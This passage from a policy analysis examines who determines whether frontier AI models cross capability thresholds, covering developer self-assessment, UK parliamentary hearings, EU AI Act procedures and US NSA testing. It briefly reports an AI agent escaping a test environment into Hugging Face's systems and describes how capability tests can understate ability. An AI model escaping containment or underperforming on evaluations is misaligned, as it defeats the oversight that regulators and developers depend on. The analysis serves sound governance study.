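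Variety among developers' thresholds has some value, because nobody yet knows the right threshold for biological help and we may learn more from five attempts than from one. Microsoft makes a similar argument for its qualitative thresholds, which it says offer flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. xAI and Magic, by contrast, rely heavily on benchmark scores, which outsiders can check more easily but which become less useful as models improve.

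The largest companies seem to accept that they need common standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight. If it produced shared definitions, readers could compare one company's "below threshold" with another's. But the companies would still write the definitions, and they have a common interest in not making them too strict.

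### Rewriting the threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, describe what happened before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Under Google's framework of February 2025, a model reached the threshold for hacking ability if it gave significant help with high-impact cyberattacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. In September, two months before the release, Google replaced that threshold with one that a model would reach if it gave enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

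Google also changed its tests. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 challenges in its older "hard" set, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google had built a new set, saying it expected the old challenges to become inadequate soon. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 new ones. Watchorn and Frederiksen conclude that the model "may have" reached the old threshold and could count as below the new one without having become any safer.

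The charge is plausible but unproven. Solving 11 of 12 test problems doesn't show that the model makes real attacks ten times cheaper, and Google might have ruled that it fell short under the old wording too. Google also had a good reason to use new tests, because Gemini 3 Pro had nearly saturated the old ones. The model's score of zero out of 13 on the new tests is evidence that there were harder tasks it couldn't do.

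The change of wording is more troubling than the change of tests. The threshold used to concern what an attacker would save, but it now concerns how much damage would follow, which also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves. These are harder to measure, so the company has more room for judgment. A model could become much better at hacking while the company's estimate of the harm stayed the same. Google could have removed most of the suspicion by assessing Gemini 3 Pro against both versions of the threshold and publishing both results.

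A company can rewrite its risk tiers without weakening them, and sometimes it has to under European rules. Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice requires a company to have at least one risk tier that its model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one. Adding a tier is different from moving an existing one, but readers can't always tell which has happened, because companies often don't explain their changes. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that seemed to have become weaker between versions without clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider can't easily tell whether an update was sensible or just convenient for the company.

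### Why leave it to the developer at all?

The best argument for letting developers assess their own models is that they can do it during development. OpenAI's highest capability level, Critical, requires safeguards while a model is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Somebody has to notice when a partly trained model reaches that level, possibly before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. The developer also starts with records and expertise that outsiders lack. To match that expertise, an agency would have to hire scarce specialists away from the companies it was supposed to judge.

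Self-assessment is also quick and costs the public little. The company already runs many of the tests to find out what it has built, and it can decide within days of seeing the results. If it is unsure, it can add safeguards before determining whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Much of this, however, supports having the developer run the tests more than it supports letting the developer make the final decision. A company can run the tests, pay for them and hand over the results while somebody else decides what they mean. Speed is an advantage only if the quick answer is right, and a company in a hurry to release has a reason to prefer the answer that its model has not crossed the threshold.

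Outsiders can also get access to a model before release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public got it, according to a government statement that Lloyd quotes. In the same month, September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Both companies were within their rights because the tests are voluntary, so the obstacle was a lack of permission rather than technical difficulty.

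The usual objection to self-assessment is commercial pressure. Watchorn and Frederiksen call it an axiom of public policy that self-regulation fails when vast sums are at stake, and they mention tobacco, gambling and finance. Those comparisons are suggestive, but AI companies have sometimes acted against their short-term interest. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview from general sale when its framework did not require it to. A company that causes a disaster also stands to lose a great deal, so its interests partly overlap with the public's. They conflict when the company would gain from a release and other people would bear most of the damage, as they would in a pandemic or an attack on a power grid.

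Companies increasingly respond to the complaint that nobody checks their work by inviting in outside evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported one promise of such access in September 2026, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Invited evaluators can find mistakes, but the company still decides whether its model has crossed the threshold and, as British legislators discovered, may also decide what the evaluators can publish.

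### The question in Westminster

The UK has an institute that tests AI models, but no law requires anyone to cooperate with it. On September 22, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to give evidence. One question in its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) was whether AI companies should be allowed to decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release.

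Former employees spoke first at the hearing on October 13. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, described the industry's tolerance for risk as "catastrophically high". He said he had felt some pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, said there had been resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous.

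This testimony is relevant to self-assessment because a company that discourages the word "dangerous" may find it harder to rule that one of its models is dangerous. But both men were talking mainly about how OpenAI described its technology, and neither gave an example of the company changing a verdict on a model. Adler left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture may have changed since.

The companies' witnesses appeared next. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists them as Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta, most of them policy executives. They do not seem to have presented a common position. The next day, in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, described "disarray among the tech giants" over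 what the rules should be. He added that senior officials, who appeared last, had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. Byrne was arguing for new rules, so his summary is not neutral.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the committee published on November 18, says that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The report found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, legal powers to access models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and any power to halt a deployment. It praises the AI Security Institute but points out that the institute is not a regulator. It says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ".

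That last gap matters most for determinations. If the institute tested a model and told the developer it was dangerous, but the developer disagreed, the developer's view would prevail. Testing by a public body doesn't change who decides unless a legal rule sets out what happens after a disagreement.

The committee soon had trouble getting access itself. METR had used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and had published its report with passages removed. Byrne wrote to ask about them. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the full report, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others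 to verify METR's work".

That report covers a subject close to one of Anthropic's own thresholds, which applies to models that compress two years of progress into one. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, and estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed. This doesn't mean a model has crossed the threshold. If AI caused, say, 60% of the extra speed, it would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.6 rather than 2, and well-specified tasks are only part of research. But the figures are close enough to the threshold for the report's omitted details to matter, and Anthropic decides both whether a model has crossed it and who may read those details.

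Ministers have so far preferred to leave things as they are. In a written answer on December 3, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment and has strong relationships with developers including Anthropic. Three days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone.

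Reynolds's objection is about bargaining power. It shows that a country with few frontier developers may be unable to overrule AI companies, but not that those companies are good judges of their own models. The committee also noted that most leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction, but still recommended legislation. The EU depends on many of the same foreign companies, and it has given the European Commission the power to overrule them.

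## How does the European Commission classify a model?

The European Commission can place AI models in one legal category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act govern how a model enters the category, and Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it adds a model itself. The Act calls the company responsible for a model, usually its developer, the "provider".

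### Two routes into the category

A model can enter the category without an official decision. Under Article 51, it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks. Passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it has them. A model trained with less compute can also have such capabilities, and its developer should then notify the Commission unprompted. But Article 51 names no benchmark or score, so the developer would have to conclude for itself that its model was powerful enough to attract extra duties. Few companies are likely to volunteer, so the compute threshold probably determines almost every classification made without an official decision.

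The other route is designation, in which the Commission rules that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

The Commission must also amend the compute threshold, and add to the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the AI Act Service Desk. The Commission decides when a change is necessary. Its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies in October 2025 on subjects including the compute threshold, safety benchmarks and a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of July 27, 2026.

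### The procedure

The steps and deadlines below come from the text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 52*.

| Step | Who acts | On what evidence | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developer | Information showing that the model meets the condition | Within two weeks of the model meeting it, or of the developer learning that it will |
| Rebuttal | Developer | Substantiated arguments about the model's specific characteristics | With the notification |
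| Reply | Commission | The developer's arguments | No deadline |
| Designation | Commission | The criteria in Annex XIII | At any time |
| Reassessment | Developer asks, Commission decides | New, objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation | Request after six months at the earliest; no deadline for the answer |
| Published list | Commission | Classifications and designations so far | No date for the first list; the Commission must then keep it up to date |

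Only the developer faces a fixed deadline. It has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can begin before the model exists because developers plan their compute in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). Early notification gives the Commission time to prepare, but it can contain little more than a plan and a compute estimate.

A developer that wants to contest the classification must submit its arguments with the notification and show that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. Read literally, the rule requires a developer that gives notice at the planning stage to make this case about a model it hasn't trained. The Commission could presumably accept evidence later, but Article 52 does not provide for it.

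If the Commission finds the developer's arguments inadequate, it must reject them, and the model counts as one with systemic risk. No rule covers arguments that succeed, though the model would presumably leave the category. The model probably stays in the category while the developer waits, since Article 51 classifies a model as soon as it meets the condition. If so, a slow reply would burden the developer more than the public.

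### What the Commission weighs in a designation

Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must take into account, starting with the number of parameters (the model's weights), the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used in training. If the exact computation is unknown, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training run. It also considers the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images.

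The remaining criteria concern what the model can do and who uses it. The capability criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission states in its published answers on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The criteria on users are not directly related to danger. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end users.

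The annex doesn't weight these criteria. The preamble calls for an "overall assessment", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, so a model with modest training compute and alarming hacking scores could qualify, and perhaps so could a less capable model that much of European business depends on. The Commission needs that freedom, because a fixed formula would miss some dangerous models, just as the operation count does. However, a developer with a model below 10^25 operations can't predict whether the Commission will designate that model. More detailed rules would help, but in February 2026 *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal Commission document that gave rules on the designation criteria low priority for the year.

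Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model when it "becomes aware" of one that presents systemic risks and that nobody has notified it about. This power is most useful against a developer that should have notified the Commission and didn't. The Commission may learn of such a model from benchmark results or press reports, and since August it has also had less public sources. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI companies and a separate channel for firms that build products on other companies' models.

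Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider. The request must rest on reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. This is a sensible way for a public authority with few staff to avoid constant requests, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the Commission reconsiders. The right to ask applies only to models the Commission has designated, so a developer whose model entered the category through the operation count has no equivalent right under Article 52.

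### Has the Commission designated or listed any model?

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a designation or published its list of models. Its August announcement of enforcement names no designated model, and its overview of the law, *AI Act*, apparently names none either. Claims on unofficial websites about which models are on the list remain unconfirmed.

Some models are almost certainly already classified as having systemic risk, because this happens automatically to models above the threshold. The AI Office also seems to have a working idea of which companies have such models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that when the Office sent its first formal questions in August, providers of models with systemic risk received additional ones about their extra duties. Mätzler is a lawyer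 whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he had direct knowledge of the process, but his clients had an interest in it.

Outsiders still need the published list. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can't easily find out whether that model's developer has the extra duties, and a researcher can't check whether the Commission has missed a model. The Commission must protect trade secrets, which may give it reason for caution, but that would justify leaving out details about a model more easily than leaving out its name. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission also declined to tell reporters which versions of the models were available in the EU.

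### Where the evidence comes from

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel developers to supply evidence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the developer. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say.

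The AI Office can also run its own tests after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to do so to check whether a company is complying with the Act when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks from models with systemic risk. The office can appoint outside experts to do the work, and it can request access to the model through an API (the connection that lets other software use a model) or by other technical means, including source code.

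These powers suit models already in the systemic-risk category better than models that might belong there. The model described earlier, for example, was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The AI Office could not investigate it for systemic risks, because Article 92 reserves such investigations for models with systemic risk. It would probably have to investigate compliance instead, asking whether the model had high-impact capabilities and the developer should therefore have notified the Commission. It would have to request documents and find them insufficient before it could test the model.

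The Commission could avoid this by designating the model on public evidence and testing it afterwards. If the model were on sale, officials could buy access, but they could then test only the version with safeguards. Article 92 doesn't expressly mention a version without safeguards. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to cover one, though a developer might contest that. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work and how it selects outside experts, and those rules could settle whether officials can test a version without safeguards. According to Bertuzzi, procedural rules for general-purpose models were among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

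The Commission can enforce both powers with fines. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum is the same whether a company breaks one of the Act's main rules, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for misleading answers and refused access, but Article 101 has only one. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent.

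A high maximum fine for bad answers matters because the Commission gets most of its evidence from the companies it is judging. If the penalty for hiding a test result were much smaller than the penalty for breaching the duties it would trigger, a cynical company might hide the result. But before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

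### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

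Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she didn't name them. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some for months. It asked how the companies protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or AIs. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published little or nothing about their training data.

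The questions that Virkkunen described all concern how companies behave once they have the extra duties, not whether a model belongs in the category. That is a reasonable place to start, since the leading developers' models are far above the threshold and nobody seriously disputes their status. But the requests reveal little about how the Commission would handle a disputed classification. The questions about outside evaluators are the most relevant to such a dispute, because the answers would help the Commission judge how far to trust a company's own test results.

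The requests followed a serious incident in July, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts may be true if the blog post came first, and in either case the Commission learned what had happened from the company.

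On September 11, after more questions about OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". According to Cornelißen, he said the Commission could evaluate models and demand that companies reduce their risks, and he mentioned recalls as a last resort. Regnier was talking about models that everyone already treats as advanced, so this threat, too, concerned conduct rather than classification.

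### Who would do the work?

The AI Office has few people for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff. Two days later, a Commission official counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On either count, the unit has about one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI has identified above the threshold. Applying the threshold is supposed to be the easy part, and looking for dangerous models below it would take more people.

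Some of those 33 models are old, and one team can cover several versions from the same company. The AI Office also doesn't have to examine every model equally. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which scored the company frameworks discussed earlier, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The August requests seem to take a similar approach. The office can also wait to examine models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's published answers.

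But the office's workload is growing. Since July 27 it has had sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That would cover a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, if the EU budget allows. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two main units have 71 people and are expected to gain about 40, which would bring them to roughly 110. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

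He also compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's rules taking effect, but it was larger and had experience of competition cases. The comparison suggests that a new enforcement team can act quickly, but it is weaker evidence about capability determinations, which require people who can run a difficult hacking test and judge whether the result reflects the model's full ability.

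The Commission relies partly on outsiders for that expertise. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, whose job includes supporting the testing and evaluation of models. It can also call on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes their appointment. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including tests of AI agents. Outside help makes a small unit more capable, but its own staff still have to choose the tests, interpret the results and defend the conclusion if a developer challenges it.

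### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is now considering "embedded evaluations" to learn more than it can from documents and an API. In these evaluations, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. On November 27, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

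Embedded evaluators could see much of what outsiders miss. The Commission's list of what they might access includes training data, monitoring systems, incident records and models that a company uses only internally. An evaluator with that access might notice that a low score came from a small token budget, or that the company had abandoned a test after a worrying result. Evaluators who talk to staff could also examine claims that can only be judged with knowledge of the company's daily work, such as Anthropic's explanation of its faster research.

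In its questions for the workshop, the AI Office asks who should grade the evaluators, how long they should stay and how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work. It also asks on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should disclose if the missing material affects its conclusions. The British committee faced that last problem with METR's report on Anthropic. The office also asks about cooling-off periods and rotating evaluators, since people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their outlook.

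It is unclear whether the Commission could force a developer to accept such a team. Article 92 covers access to a model by technical means, and Article 91 covers documents and information. Neither mentions a right to work on the developer's premises or question its staff. The Commission might be able to interpret its powers broadly enough to cover part of the arrangement, and a company might agree to the rest to show good faith. But companies with more to hide would be less likely to agree.

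### What the legal power adds

The Commission can classify a model against its developer's wishes, which no British official can do. It also sells no models, so it lacks the developer's most obvious reason to decide that a model is below the threshold.

The Commission also faces political pressure from the United States. Soares notes that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Most of the models at issue are American, so a designation could become a trade dispute. There is no evidence that this has influenced the AI Office, but politicians could easily avoid a dispute over a borderline model, especially because under Article 52 the Commission "may" designate a model and doesn't have to explain why it hasn't.

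The Commission's reliance on the developer's data is a more lasting weakness than its shortage of staff, which money could fix. The reliance matters less when the developer is reporting how many operations it used to train a model. Even a small office can check that figure against the size of the computing cluster and the length of the training run, and a developer that reports a false figure risks a very large fine.

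Capability is harder to supervise because a developer can report a misleading result without saying anything false. For example, it might test its model with a small token budget when a larger one would have shown far greater ability. If it reports the score and the budget accurately, the Commission has little basis for a fine, even though the low score may lead it to take no action on the model. To catch this, officials need someone with the expertise to recognize that the budget was too small, and the access and computing power to rerun the test. Article 92 gives them the legal power to obtain that access for models already in the category. For other models, they may have to decide on classification before they can get access, using weaker evidence than they could obtain afterwards.

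## How does the US government decide with a classified test?

The US government uses a classified test and, at least on paper, can only ask developers for evidence, whereas the European Commission uses published criteria and can compel developers to supply it. The US rules are in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

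### What Section 3 provides

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the classified hacking test, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The NSA is the government's codebreaking and electronic spying agency, and CISA defends civilian networks. The steps below come from the text in the Federal Register.

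| Step | Who acts | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Build the test and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | None |
| Ask whether a model under development is covered | Developer | Free to ask or not |
| Rule that a model is covered | NSA Director | None |
| Share the assessment with the developer | Government, "as appropriate" | Cannot demand it |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | Developer | Free to refuse |
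| Choose trusted partners for early access | Developer and government together | Free to refuse |

Before making a determination, the NSA Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, plus other defense officials as appropriate, but doesn't need their agreement. The agencies had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, about the test and the framework, but the Director doesn't have to consult NIST about a particular model.

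The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which may be well before a public launch. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and Trump refused to sign it. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), his adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the government has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. A company that asks a month before launch might not get an answer in time.

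### How voluntary is it?

Section 3 says that it does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance for new models, and a developer can refuse to hand over a model. But *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that nothing in the order makes the NSA Director wait for a developer's request before applying the label. Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers can decline the program but not the label.

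Koopman is right about the legal power, but the NSA needs access to a model to test it, and before release that generally requires the developer's cooperation. After release it can get access as other customers do, but by then it has missed the chance to examine the model early, and it may be testing only the version with safeguards. A label the developer didn't ask for therefore matters mainly because of what other parts of the government might do with it.

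Tillipman expects most of the pressure to come through government contracts. An agency that buys AI could favor bidders who have gone through the NSA's process, and later make it a condition of bidding. Contractors would pass the condition on to their suppliers, so it could affect a developer with no federal contract of its own. She compares this to FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. It began as guidance from the White House budget office and became, in practice, a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress then wrote it into law. The comparison is good, but she was forecasting, because she wrote before the framework existed.

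The government also has blunter tools. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts this history from the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the right.

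An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Both views may be correct. A court can strike down a license requirement, but it has little to rule on when a company agrees to a government request after seeing what happened to a competitor.

These events reveal little about the classified test, which wasn't due until August 1. The Commerce Department apparently acted against Anthropic after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the department acted without formal testing or an agreed threshold. The administration later lifted the restrictions, but it had controlled the release of two companies' models before it had a finished threshold.

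### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went over the final version with a larger group of companies on August 4. They didn't publish it, although the order classifies the test but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that the framework being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

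Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and want models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a large concession by companies, because they use unreleased models in their own work. But the word could also refer to government employees.

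The leaked definition doesn't quite match the order. Under the order, a model is covered if it reaches a threshold of hacking ability. The leaked definition also depends on whether the model is closed and how it compares with the best models. The phrase "national security risks" might include help with biological weapons, or it might only mean hacking. If the leak is accurate, a model could be dangerously good at hacking and still fall outside the program because its developer plans to publish the weights.

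That exclusion covers the strongest Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for them, because it relies on developers cooperating before release. That is fair, since a Chinese company is unlikely to send its model to the NSA. The argument is weaker for American open models, because their developers could cooperate and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Some makers of open models would prefer to be included. Nolan reports that they fear customers will choose "government-approved" closed models, even though the label is a warning about a model's abilities, not an endorsement.

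In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued. The AI framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What has the NSA decided so far?

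As of early December, no designation of a named model appeared to be public. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he named no companies and that his remarks didn't establish that the program was fully operating.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or explain what standard they had failed. Since the order gives nobody the power to reject a model, either the companies agreed to hold back or the government used some other authority.

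VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. This is one journalist's account, based on unnamed sources. If it is right, the American system is stricter in practice than the order suggests, and outsiders can't count or check the NSA's determinations.

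### Why keep the test secret, and why the NSA?

Tillipman criticizes the arrangement but accepts that the test should stay confidential. If the government published its prompts, attack methods and scoring rules, developers could train their models to do well or badly on the test. Publishing a realistic hacking test could also give attackers useful techniques or reveal what the NSA knows about other countries' methods.

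The encryption episode is probably the best argument for giving the job to the NSA, because few other institutions could judge whether a mathematical advance threatens the codes that protect the internet. A civilian office has tested dozens of the leading models, so VandeHei goes too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test them. But the NSA can draw on tens of thousands of people at its headquarters and on classified knowledge of real attacks.

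Members of both parties value its expertise. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, calls it critical in Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access. Both also want the Commerce Department involved.

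Using a spy agency also creates problems for access and security. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that sending a model to a US signals intelligence agency may raise security concerns in a foreign developer's home country. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

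The NSA doesn't sell models, but it wants to use them. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Because the NSA may get early access to the models it labels, it has a reason to apply the label to more of them. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply its tools. Outsiders cannot tell which reason matters more, or whether either has affected a ruling.

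### One official and one kind of danger

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch errors. But three agencies share the work on the threshold, and the order's wording leaves some doubt about which decision belongs to the Director. The objection holds on either reading, because the NSA helps write the test and no outsider has a right to see the results.

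Errors are likely in this kind of testing. The NSA could clear a dangerous model, for example, if it tested the model with too small a token budget. A developer told only the verdict couldn't point out the mistake, and might not want to. If the NSA wrongly judged a safe model dangerous, that would also be hard to correct, because the order creates no right of appeal.

The government could tell developers when to expect a review while keeping the detailed attack tests classified. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests doing this with a public screen based on computing power or capability. Export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. A compute screen would have the same weaknesses as any compute threshold, but a plain description of the abilities that concern the government would help developers plan and give attackers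 little useful information.

The order's test covers only hacking ability. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, want determinations to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that speed up AI research. Under the order as written, a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking. The NSA is an obvious judge of hacking ability but not of laboratory biology, so more than one agency would probably have to apply a broader test.

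### Assessors at federally funded research centers

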